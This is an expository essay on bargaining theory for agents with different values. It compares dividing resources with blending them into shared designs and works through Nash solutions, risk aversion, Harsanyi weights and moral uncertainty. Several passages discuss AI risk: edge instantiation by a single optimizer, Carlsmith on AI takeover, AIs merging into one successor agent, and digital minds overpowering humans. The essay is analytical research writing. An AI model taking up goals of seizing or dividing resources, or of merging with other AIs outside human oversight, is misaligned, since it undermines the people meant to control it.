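# Dividing Resources or Blending Outcomes: How Agents with Different Values Settle a Bargain

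## What is bargained over, and what dividing and blending mean

Agents with different values who must share a future can settle their differences in two main ways. They can divide the resources and let each party run its own part, or they can agree on one use of the whole that suits all of them tolerably well. The mathematics for comparing these deals comes from bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory that studies how parties choose among agreements when each could gain from one. Philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to larger questions, such as how people with different moral views, or AI systems with their own goals, might share a planet or several billion galaxies.

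Suppose two parties of equal power must agree on how to use a large empty region. One wants wilderness there and the other wants cities. They could split the region in half, with the wilderness party planting forest and bringing back wolves in the north while the city party builds in the south. This is a division, a deal in which each party gets a share of the resources and uses it by its own values. They could instead cover the whole region with small towns set in continuous forest, with bridges for animals over the railways. This is a blend, because the same resources, used in one way, serve both parties' values. A use of resources that scores well on two or more value systems, as the forest towns might, is called a hybrid good.

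A party's territory is the share it controls under a division. Territory can be land, a period of time or part of a budget. For example, the wilderness party could have the whole region for a thousand years and the city party could have it afterwards. A blend usually uses land in a way that neither party would have chosen for itself. A chessboard of woods and city blocks is still a division, however small the squares, because each square holds what one of the parties would have put there.

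Under a division, the parties bargain over inputs. The economics paper *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity* models this with two agents who split a stock of goods, each using its share in its own production process. Each agent cares about its output, but they only have to agree on the shares, and neither needs to be able to verify what the other produces. Under a blend, the parties bargain over the outcome itself. They have to agree on a design, and each needs some assurance that the other will stick to it.

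Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, discusses a case similar to the wilderness one. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most habitats. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will be able to impose its values. If victory is worth 100 to each side, defeat is worth 0, and the odds are even, each side expects 50. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so a deal could remove most of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik values such a deal at roughly 60 for each side. The figures are invented, but compromise can generally produce such gains when two sides' values conflict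 without being exact opposites.

### Utility, returns and the bargaining solution

A party's utility is a number for each outcome, higher for the outcomes it prefers. The utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between their utilities. Each party's zero and unit are arbitrary, so two parties that both have a utility of 60 are not necessarily equally happy. In the case of the region, a party's utility is 100 if all of the region is used exactly as the party wishes, and 0 if none of it is.

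With linear returns, each further unit of resources adds as much utility as the one before. With diminishing returns, each further unit adds less, and in the extreme case the party is satiated and more resources add nothing. The table gives an example of each.

| Share of the region | Linear returns | Diminishing returns | Satiated at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
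| 25% | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 71 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The values in the diminishing-returns column are 100 times the square root of the share. A party with diminishing returns would much rather have half the region for certain (worth 71) than toss a coin for all of it (worth 50 on average). A party with linear returns would value the two options equally.

The difference between these columns is very large on a cosmic scale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could in principle affect. For someone whose returns are linear, an ideal society that fills the Milky Way, with the other galaxies put to no very good use, achieves only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. The essay *Stratified Utopia* considers values whose returns diminish quickly, such as raising children or enjoying the weekend, and suggests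 that 1% of the cosmos would satisfy them 99% as well as all of it.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Suppose that the two parties would then fight over the region, each with an even chance of winning all of it, so that each expects 50. This assumption matters because if the land would run wild without a deal, the wilderness party would already have what it wants and no reason to sign anything. The assumption also limits what the parties can gain from a division. Tomasik notes that when two goals exclude each other and neither side minds risk, a guaranteed split is worth no more to them than a gamble at the same odds. Parties with linear returns who split the region in half therefore gain only what they would have lost by fighting.

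The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. If forest towns are worthless to both parties and returns are linear, every way of drawing the line is on the frontier, since moving the line helps one party as much as it hurts the other. If the towns are worth 60 to each party, the even split, which gives each 50, is no longer on the frontier, because both would rather have the towns.

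A frontier usually holds many outcomes, and the Nash bargaining solution picks the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived this rule from a few conditions on what rational bargainers would accept, including that two parties in exactly symmetrical positions should gain equally. Suppose the parties can choose between towns worth 60 to each and a wilder design worth 70 to the wilderness party and 54 to the city party. With a disagreement point of 50 for each, the first option gives gains of 10 and 10, with a product of 100. The second has a larger total, but its gains are 20 and 4, with a product of 80, so the rule picks the first. The choice doesn't depend on the unit in which either party measures its utility, and it shouldn't if that unit is arbitrary.

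Each side's power affects the bargain through the disagreement point, which is what the sides can expect without a deal. In a variant of Tomasik's example, the ecologists would have an 80% chance of winning the race, so the disagreement point is 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. With the frontier that Tomasik assumes, the solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain more from the deal, about 14 compared with 8, but still end up with much less than the ecologists.

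Actual deals often mix the two forms. The city party might give the wilderness party mountains in exchange for a flat coast that the wilderness party values less than the mountains. When the motives are ethical, such an exchange can be a moral trade, which makes the world better by each party's own moral view. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of one person who starts recycling if another stops littering. The parties might also both pay to save a rare crane that nests in the region. The crane's survival is a moral public good, which many parties want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. One party might also give up land in return for limits on what the other does on its own land, such as how it treats farm animals.

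### Edge instantiation and the hope placed in many optimizers

AI researchers are interested in bargains partly because they worry about what a single powerful optimizer would do if it got everything. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme that the optimizer's designers would not recognize as what they meant. The standard example comes from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to make this learned signal the basic motivation of more intelligent machines. In *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky recounts his objection that such a machine, once superintelligent, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score rises with the number of smiles and does not depend on their size, the best plan for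 a given amount of matter is to make each smile as small as possible.

Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would surely tell a smile from a molecular picture of one, since people can. Yudkowsky answered that the training examples cannot settle the matter, because a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits the examples as well as a rule that excludes them. He added that even a machine with a flawless concept of a human smile would, once powerful enough, wire real faces into a permanent smile and mass-produce them. This second answer goes deeper because the problem it describes requires only a score and a very thorough search for the way to maximize it, even if the machine knows exactly what a smile is. Simple patches tend to move the maximum to some other odd extreme.

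Perhaps, then, no single optimizer should get everything. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested giving every person on Earth an AI, so that if a few million turned out bad, the other few billion could deal with them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues more formally that even if no single AI model shares a user's utility function, some weighted average of many models' functions may come very close to it. Competition among the models can then give the user the full benefit of one perfectly aligned model. This result is about AI providers competing to serve a person, which is quite different from optimizers dividing a galaxy.

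The philosopher Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, thinks it is a common intuition that many optimizers are safer than one, but has not found a strong argument for it. One candidate is that rivals would hold each optimizer below, say, 90% of its possible utility, and that the weird extremes lie above that level. Carlsmith objects that "the most you can get" always depended on the options available, and that a smaller set of options still has a maximum. Carlsmith also imagines the agents dividing up the universe, so that one fills its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. A person who cares for none of these is no better off than if there were paperclips everywhere.

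That last picture is a division, in which each optimizer still searches for its own maximum but with fewer resources. A blend constrains the design somewhat, because the design has to score well by several standards at once, and molecular smileys, for example, are worth nothing to a party that wants forests. So how much hope to place in bargaining depends a good deal on whether the parties would divide resources or blend outcomes.

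### How much a party wants, and how exactly

Two features of a party's values bear on that choice. One is how fast its utility grows with the amount of resources it gets. The other is how much it values an outcome that comes close to its ideal but misses. People often confuse the two, since the standard example of a dangerous optimizer, a machine that turns everything into paperclips, has linear returns and also places no value on near misses. But a party can have one of these traits without the other. Someone who wants as many trees as possible, and is nearly as pleased with street trees as with wild ones, has linear returns but values near misses highly. Someone who wants a single valley kept free of every human trace, and does not care what happens elsewhere, stops gaining utility after a small amount of resources and places little value on near misses.

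In the region example, if each party values a hectare of forest town at 60% of a hectare of its ideal, the blend gives each the equivalent of 60% of the region, against 50% under an even split. The blend is therefore better with linear returns, by 60 to 50, and with the square-root returns in the table, by 77 to 71. If the forest town counts for only 30%, the even split is better in both cases, by 50 to 30 and by 71 to 55. The shape of the returns changes the size of the gap, but which deal is better depends on how much each party values the forest town.

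Returns mainly affect how large a share each party gets. If the wilderness party is satiated at a tenth of the region and the city party has linear returns, the line moves north until the wilderness party holds just that tenth. The wilderness party then gets 100 and the city party gets 90. Returns also have some effect on whether dividing beats blending. This division is better than the 60% blend, which would leave the wilderness party at 100 and the city party at 60, because when one side needs very little, dividing the territory leaves almost all of it to the other.

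*No Easy Eutopia* uses one label for both features. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best on that view. They argue that, on linear views, a future can be worth more than half as much as the best feasible one only if civilization uses almost all the resources within reach and also puts them to a very specific use. The second condition rests on their judgement that the best uses of resources probably yield far more value per unit than almost any others. They note that a view with a ceiling on value can be just as strict about how resources are used, but on such a view a large quantity of second-rate use can make up for the poor quality.

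Forethought expects little gain from trade between views that are linear in resources and do not discount the future. The argument depends on whether a single design can come close to both sides' ideals. If the best use of resources on each view is highly particular, no shared design is likely to do much better than each side keeping its own share. But the same essay describes a case where blending could work. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who have a great deal of both. If each side rated such beings at 95% of its ideal, and both had linear returns, each would get 95% of its ideal outcome from the blend, compared with 50% from an even split.

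## Dividing one resource: how each party's returns set the shares

If no hybrid good comes close enough to both parties' ideals, the parties do better to divide, and they then have to agree on the shares. In the simplest model, they divide one resource of size 1, such as a stretch of uniform land. The first party gets a share x and the second gets the rest, 1 − x. Each cares only about its own share, and if they fail to agree, neither gets anything. Because the disagreement point is zero, the Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two utilities.

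Suppose the first party's utility is x^a and the second's is (1 − x)^b. An exponent of 1 means linear returns, an exponent of 1/2 means square-root returns, and the closer the exponent is to 0, the faster returns diminish. The product x^a × (1 − x)^b is largest where its logarithm, a ln x + b ln(1 − x), is largest. Moving a little of the resource from the second party to the first raises the logarithm at the rate a/x and lowers it at the rate b/(1 − x). At the best division the two rates are equal, so a(1 − x) = bx, and therefore

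x = a/(a + b).

Each party's share is proportional to its exponent. The table gives the results for several pairs of parties. Each party's utility runs from 0 (no land) to 1 (all the land).

| First party | Second party | Shares | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 50% and 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Square root | Square root | 50% and 50% | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Linear | Square root | 67% and 33% | 0.67 and 0.58 |
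| Linear | Exponent of 0.1 | 91% and 9% | 0.91 and 0.79 |
| Linear | Satiated at 1% | 99% and 1% | 0.99 and 1.00 |

Two parties with linear utility get half each. Nash reached the same result for people who bargain with money, showing that both make the same profit if their utility rises in proportion to money. But when one party's utility is linear and the other's is the square root of its share, the linear party gets two thirds. The other party's utility is then 0.58, compared with 0.71 under an even split.

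The satiated party in the last row needs a separate calculation. Its utility rises evenly from 0 to 1 as its share goes from 0 to 1%, then stays at 1. Below 1%, giving this party more land raises the product, because doubling its share doubles its utility and lowers the linear party's utility by less than 1%. Above 1%, more land adds nothing to the satiated party's utility and still lowers the linear party's, so the product falls. The satiated party therefore gets exactly 1% of the land, which gives it its maximum utility and leaves the linear party with 99% of its own maximum.

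### Why diminishing returns cost a party land

The square-root party gets less because it cares more about having at least some land, so it has more to fear from a breakdown. Suppose the linear party demands two thirds and the square-root party demands half. If the linear party gives way, its utility falls from 0.67 to 0.50, a loss of 25%, so it will hold out as long as it thinks the risk of ending up with nothing is lower than that. If the square-root party gives way, its utility falls from 0.71 to 0.58, a loss of only 18%, so it will tolerate less risk and is more likely to back down.

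Utility in this theory measures a party's preferences over gambles, so diminishing returns and risk aversion are the same thing. Economists usually state the general result in terms of risk, saying that the more risk-averse a party is, the less it gets in Nash bargaining. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, trace the first formal statements to Roth in 1979 and to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler in 1981. Grech and Tejada (2018), in *Divide the dollar and conquer more*, also credit Roth's 1979 book with the result for two players who divide a single commodity. Peters (1992), in *Risk properties*, notes that Kannai had already seen in 1977 that the two-person Nash solution is sensitive to risk in this way.

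The proof is short. Let u₀ be one party's utility and u the utility of a more risk-averse party that replaces it. Then u = φ(u₀), where φ is concave, so each further unit of u₀ adds less to u than the one before. Both utilities start at zero, so φ(u₀)/u₀ is the average slope of φ up to u₀. Because φ is concave, that average is greater than the slope at u₀, so φ(u₀) > u₀φ′(u₀), and therefore u′/u < u₀′/u₀. This means that a 1% larger share raises the more risk-averse party's utility by a smaller percentage. Economists call this percentage the elasticity of utility, and Rausser and Simon show that the Nash share depends on it. A new bargainer gets more than the one it replaces if its elasticity is higher at the division the old one reached. The elasticity of x^a is a at every share, which is why the exponents alone set the shares in the table.

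The result also holds under the best-known alternative to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could get from any agreement. For a linear party against a square-root party, this means x = √(1 − x), so the linear party gets 62% and the square-root party 38%. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that risk aversion is a disadvantage under both rules. The result also doesn't depend on a disagreement point of zero. If the two parties would otherwise fight for the whole resource at even odds, each expects a utility of 0.5 without a deal, and the Nash solution gives the linear party about 63%.

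However, only the lower part of a party's utility curve matters. Suppose a party's utility rises in a straight line until it has 60% of the land and then stops. Against a linear opponent it gets half, exactly as a fully linear party would, because its share never reaches 60%. Rausser and Simon prove a stronger version of this. For any bargainer, they can construct another who gets better terms against every opponent, despite being more averse to every gamble except those with some chance of a breakdown or a comparably bad deal. Being nearly content with very little therefore weakens a party, but how quickly it tires of additional land once it has plenty makes no difference.

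The result also assumes that the parties know what they will get under the deal. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement, such as a joint venture that could fail badly. In such cases the more risk-averse player must get better terms, since otherwise it would not sign. The economist Osborne studied a strategic model in which the bargainers don't know each other's attitude to risk, and found that greater risk aversion on one side can hurt the other. In this model a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

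### Flat, outward and inward frontiers

The shape of the returns also determines the shape of the Pareto frontier, and therefore whether the parties should divide the resource at all. Suppose each party's utility is its share of the resource raised to the same exponent, and plot each division as a point (u, v), where u and v are the two utilities. If returns are linear, u + v = 1 and the frontier is a straight line. With square-root returns, u² + v² = 1, and the frontier is a quarter circle that bulges outward, so intermediate divisions are good for both parties. If returns are increasing, with an exponent of 2, then √u + √v = 1 and the frontier bends inward toward the origin. In the extreme case, each party's share is worthless below some threshold, say 60% of the resource, so a division can be useful to only one of them.

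| Returns (same for both parties) | Frontier without lotteries | Utility of an even split | Utility of a coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Bulges outward | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Linear | Straight line | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exponent of 2 | Bends inward | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Threshold at 60% | Two separate points | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column matters because the parties can agree to a lottery. By choosing its odds, they can reach, in expectation, any point on the straight line between two outcomes, which fills in every dent in the frontier. Nash allowed for lotteries from the start, and remarked that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains.

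Nash's proof of the product rule requires the set of possible outcomes to have no dents. He takes the outcome with the largest product of utilities and rescales the two utilities so that this outcome is (1, 1). No other outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) toward such an outcome would raise the product above 1, and lotteries make that step possible. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a larger region that is symmetrical between the parties and has (1, 1) on its edge. In that region, symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the only possible solution. Nash also requires that if the parties would pick an outcome from a large set, they still pick it when some of the other options are removed, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

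Lotteries also make the formula a/(a + b) unreliable if either exponent is greater than 1. Under the formula, a party with an exponent of 2 would get two thirds of the resource against a linear party, and their utilities would be 0.44 and 0.33. But a coin toss for the whole resource gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both would prefer the toss. Diminishing returns reduce a party's share, but increasing returns don't raise it above what linear returns would give.

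### Two AIs that each need 60% of the universe

The threshold case comes from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) to a mailing list about advanced AI. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. A fair lottery for control of everything gives each a 50% chance of success.

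If one AI is stronger, the lottery's odds need not be equal. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would have a 30% chance of winning and the staple AI a 50% chance, with a 20% chance that both lose. The lottery eliminates the chance that both lose, and the Nash solution divides that 20% equally, so the paperclip AI gets a 40% chance of winning and the staple AI a 60% chance.

Dai was interested in how the two AIs could carry out such a deal. Earlier that year, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had compared AIs to companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with not knowing what the other side knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep watch over the people who run the merged company. AIs might avoid this ongoing oversight too, by building a new AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it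 everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI once, while building it, which Dai thought easier than verifying the code of an AI that is already running. If so, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Such a merged agent would divide a resource differently depending on the shape of the parties' returns. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If both parties have linear returns, the agent maximizes 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), where x is the first party's share. This equals 0.4 + 0.2x, so the agent gives everything to the party with the larger weight. If both have square-root returns, it maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). It then divides the resource in proportion to the squares of the weights, 0.36 to 0.16, so the parties get about 69% and 31%.

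Weights are a poor way to implement a compromise between parties with linear returns. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the party with the larger weight gets the whole resource, and at 0.5 and 0.5 the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions. With square-root returns, a small change in the weights produces a small change in the shares, and the parties can reach any division by choosing the right weights.

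In the paperclip case, the merged agent would pursue whichever goal it thought more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai traces the problem to standard decision theory, in which a lottery between two outcomes can never be better than both of them. To satisfy both AIs, the merged agent would have to strictly prefer the coin toss to the certainty of either paperclips or staples. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational by the usual definition, and that this definition may be too narrow for agents that represent groups.

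### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

The case for weighted sums rests largely on a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Suppose each member of a group obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the group's choices obey them too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

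*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies the idea to a machine that two parties build together. If the machine can randomize and the parties share the same beliefs, a policy is on the Pareto frontier exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. This is consistent with Dai. The coin toss between paperclips and staples is on the frontier, and it maximizes the sum if the weights are equal and both goals are equally achievable. But choosing paperclips or staples for certain then gives the same sum, so maximizing it doesn't require the machine to toss the coin.

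One proposed repair is to choose the weights at random. The parties bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw once from it, and build an agent that uses the drawn weights. In Dai's case they would draw either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, with equal probability. The finished agent is an ordinary maximizer with a single goal, and the fairness lies entirely in how the parties chose that goal. They would need to give up their resources before the draw, since afterwards the loser would have a strong reason to back out. The method is suitable only where the frontier is flat or bends inward, since two parties with square-root returns would do better with an even split.

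The theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against putting all the utilities on a common scale and weighting them equally. The paper is about agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but may still gain by cooperating with similar agents who have other values. To reach the frontier, they all have to maximize the same weighted sum. But if the weights come from a standard scaling method, some agents may end up worse off than if they had never cooperated, so Treutlein prefers to choose the compromise with a bargaining solution such as Nash's.

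In the two-party model, this can happen when a linear party and a square-root party, each with utility scaled from 0 to 1, are weighted equally. The sum of their utilities is x + √(1 − x), where x is the linear party's share. It is largest when the square-root party gets 25% of the resource, which gives that party a utility of 0.5. If the square-root party had a 60% chance of winning the whole resource in a fight, its expected utility from fighting would be 0.6, so it should refuse the deal. The Nash solution never gives a party less than it would get without an agreement, because it starts from that outcome.

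Weighted sums have a different problem if the parties have different beliefs. Dai imagines two AIs that find a locked safe and are each 90% sure of the combination, but of different combinations. Trying a combination uses up 2 units of utility and the contents are worth 3, so each AI would try its own, for an expected return of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect a return of only 1.35, and leave the safe alone.

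Critch derives the correct rule for such cases. The machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and over time it must give more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. In effect, the parties bet their shares against each other. Suppose two parties with linear returns disagree about whether a region's climate will turn wetter. One gives this a probability of 80%, and the other 20%. They could agree that the first gets the whole region if the climate turns wetter and the second gets it if not. Each then expects to get 80% of the region, rather than the half an even split would give. Critch's rule produces the same deal. If the weights start equal and the climate turns wetter, they move to 0.8 and 0.2, and because returns are linear, the party with the larger weight gets everything.

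### Sharing with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom apply similar reasoning to a future in which people share the world with conscious digital minds. Such minds could be far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. They might be cheap to run and easy to copy, and they might think thousands of times faster than humans or feel pleasures that human brains can't produce. In one hypothetical case, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. Shulman and Bostrom call such minds super-beneficiaries.

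If digital minds are "super-beneficiaries", which get more well-being than humans from each unit of resources, a simple utilitarian sum would give them everything, and humanity should die out once it is no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be an enormous fortune. They therefore think it attractive to make both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C.

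This is close to the case of a linear party against a satiated one, and the Nash solution would be better for humans than policy C. Suppose human utility is a power of the human share, and 0.01% of resources gives humans 90% of the utility of having everything. The exponent is then about 0.011. Humans would get about 1.1% of all resources against a linear party with equal bargaining power, over a hundred times as much as under C. They would reach about 95% of their maximum utility, and the linear party would reach about 99% of its own.

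The efficiency of the digital minds doesn't affect this calculation, because it only changes the scale of their utility, which the Nash solution ignores. Unlike a sum of well-being, which depends on efficiency, a Nash bargain depends on the curvature of returns and on what each side could get without a deal. Whether this is a merit is debatable. Shulman and Bostrom note that if weights come from bargaining, super-beneficiaries can't dominate beyond their bargaining power, but that this comes "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right. Bargaining also gives no guidance to people who want to help those too weak to bargain.

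They consider it easy enough to describe a future in which both groups do very well, but harder to keep one group from trampling the other later, particularly when highly capable machines outnumber and outpace humans. One option they suggest is to make sure that most digital minds have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors.

### Dividing one person's money between moral theories

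The parties to a bargain can also be competing moral theories that one person finds plausible. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor, Jane, who is unsure which of two theories is right. According to one, she should pay for deworming pills for children far away. According to the other, she should support local soup kitchens. Jane has 60% credence in the first theory, on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming as on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the second, on which the ratio is reversed.

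The most popular approach among philosophers is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the theories' scores weighted by credence. If Jane gives d% of her money to deworming, her choice scores 100 + 4d on the deworming theory and 500 − 4d on the soup-kitchen theory. The weighted sum is 260 + 0.8d, which rises with d, so she should give everything to deworming. As in the merger of two linear parties, the side with the larger weight gets everything.

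Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should split her money 60/40, as many people would and as some large philanthropists apparently do. They propose treating each theory as if it had a representative who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in the theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. In this case they have nothing to trade, so each spends their share and Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

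In this model, the shape of the returns doesn't affect the shares unless returns are increasing. The disagreement point is the 60/40 split, which is already on the frontier because moving money from one representative to the other would always make one of them worse off. The party with diminishing returns lost out in the earlier cases because neither party owned anything until they agreed. If the parties have secure property rights beforehand, a satiable party can keep its full share or ask for something in return for giving some of it up.

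The proposal also protects Jane from a theory on which the stakes are astronomically high. If she had a tiny credence in a religion that promised to save souls from eternal damnation, maximizing the weighted sum might require her to give it all her money. Under the proposal, a representative of this religion would own only a tiny share of her money, however much was at stake according to the religion.

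When a choice doesn't involve anything divisible, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the choice equals Jane's credence in that representative's theory. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The representatives can't agree on anything, so the man has a 10% chance of dying. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper therefore offers a second version, in which the person takes whichever action the lottery makes most likely.

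*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2023) tentatively concludes that bargaining between moral theories is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. A main objection is that the outcome depends on how many decisions the theories' representatives settle at once. In the paper's example, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving a million dollars to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction. She is evenly torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the money matters most and should go to preventing extinction, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters most. If the representatives settle both questions together, each gives way on the question that matters less to its theory, so Jenny lets the two die and spends the money on preventing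 extinction. If they settle the questions separately, neither has anything to offer the other, and a coin toss decides each choice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any choice between these framings would be arbitrary unless one plans a whole life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover all the plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny should therefore decide both questions together, since she can easily do so.

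The representatives sometimes have good reason not to divide the money. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, Jane is evenly torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating anyone is bad. If each representative spends half her budget, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. On both theories, malaria nets do some good, though less than the theory's favourite cause. Suppose that on each theory, spending the whole budget on its favourite cause scores 10, on the opposing cause −10, and on malaria nets 3. Dividing the budget between the two causes then scores 0 on both theories, while spending it all on nets scores 3. The Nash solution is to spend all the money on nets.

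## When one shared design beats separate territories

The favourite causes of Jane's two theories cancel each other out, so dividing her resources between them achieves little, and a hybrid good such as malaria nets doesn't have to offer much to be the better choice. In most bargains, what one party does on its own territory is merely worthless to the other rather than harmful, so a shared design has to offer more to be better than separate territories.

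Let h be the value to each party of a hectare of some hybrid good, as a fraction of the value of a hectare of that party's ideal. As with the forest towns, two equally powerful parties with linear returns do better by blending only if h exceeds 0.5, because an even division would give each party half the value of having every hectare devoted to its ideal. The nets also meet this condition, since a score of 3 is 65% of the way from −10 to 10.

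The same threshold applies to lotteries. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) gives an example in which two agents choose the odds of three outcomes. Each agent has a favourite, worth 1 to that agent and 0 to the other, and the third outcome is worth between 0 and 0.5 to each. No efficient lottery gives the third outcome any chance, because splitting its probability equally between the two favourites makes both agents better off. With linear returns, land works the same way. If a hectare of forest towns is worth 0.4 to each party, replacing two hectares of towns with one hectare of forest and one of city raises each party's total from 0.8 to 1.

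A hybrid can beat dividing the land even if it favors one party. Suppose it is worth 0.9 to one party and 0.3 to the other. To match one hectare of the hybrid by dividing the land, they would need 0.9 hectares of the first party's ideal and 0.3 hectares of the second's, or 1.2 hectares in total. Whenever the two values add up to more than 1, no way of splitting the land gives both parties as much as the hybrid does.

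Tomasik describes a case in which paperclips fit inside a certain design of staple, but not vice versa. A staple maximizer could fill its staples with paperclips without making fewer staples, but it has no reason to do so unless it gets something in return. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has twice as much power, so that a fight would give it an expected utility of 0.67 and its rival 0.33. Suppose also that filled staples hold half as many paperclips as the same resources would yield if used only for paperclips. In the Nash solution, each side takes half the resources and the staple maximizer fills its staples. The paperclip maximizer's utility rises to 0.75 and the staple maximizer's to 0.5.

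### How much a blend can add

If two equal parties have linear returns, a hybrid design can give each at most twice what it would get by dividing the resources. Reaching that limit requires a hybrid that each party values as highly as its own ideal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of two people who each control a galaxy, one of whom cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. The first could make a blissful society somewhat freer while losing little pleasure, and the second could make a free society somewhat happier. But even if each person achieved 99.999% of the possible value in both galaxies, each would get only about twice as much as they could have alone.

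Small concessions like these also mean that a single shared design must be better to beat separate territories. Suppose each person gives up 2% of the value of their own galaxy, and this makes it worth 30% of an ideal galaxy to the other. Each then has 0.98 + 0.30 = 1.28 galaxies' worth of value, or 64% of the two-galaxy maximum. A uniform society across both galaxies would have to give each of them more than that. A design that gave each 60% would beat a plain division, which gives 50%, but not a division with these concessions.

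With N equal parties, a division gives each party 1/N of its ideal, so a blend can multiply what each gets by at most N. Larger groups could gain more in principle. But a hundredfold gain for 100 parties would require a design that is nearly optimal for 100 value systems at once, and Forethought doesn't expect one to exist in most cases. A modest gain is much easier to get. A design worth 5% of the ideal to each of 100 parties would be five times better for them than 1% of the land.

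Each new party adds demands, and meeting them makes the shared design less valuable to everyone else. Suppose each additional party reduces the others' remaining value by 10%.

| Parties sharing one design | Worth of the design to each | Worth of a separate share | Gain from blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 3.9 times |
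| 20 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.01 | Large loss |

The gain peaks at about ten parties. A hundred such parties would do best to form ten groups of ten, give each group a tenth of the land, and let each group agree on a design for its share. Everyone would then get almost four times what they would get from a separate share. Larger gains for large groups probably have to come from pooling resources for something everyone already values a little, which doesn't require a design that satisfies all their separate ideals.

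### When one party is much stronger

A party that already controls most of the land has less to gain from a hybrid. Suppose one party holds 90% of the land and the other 10%. Without a deal, each uses its own land as it likes, and their utilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Covering all the land with the hybrid would give each party 0.8, so the party with 90% would refuse.

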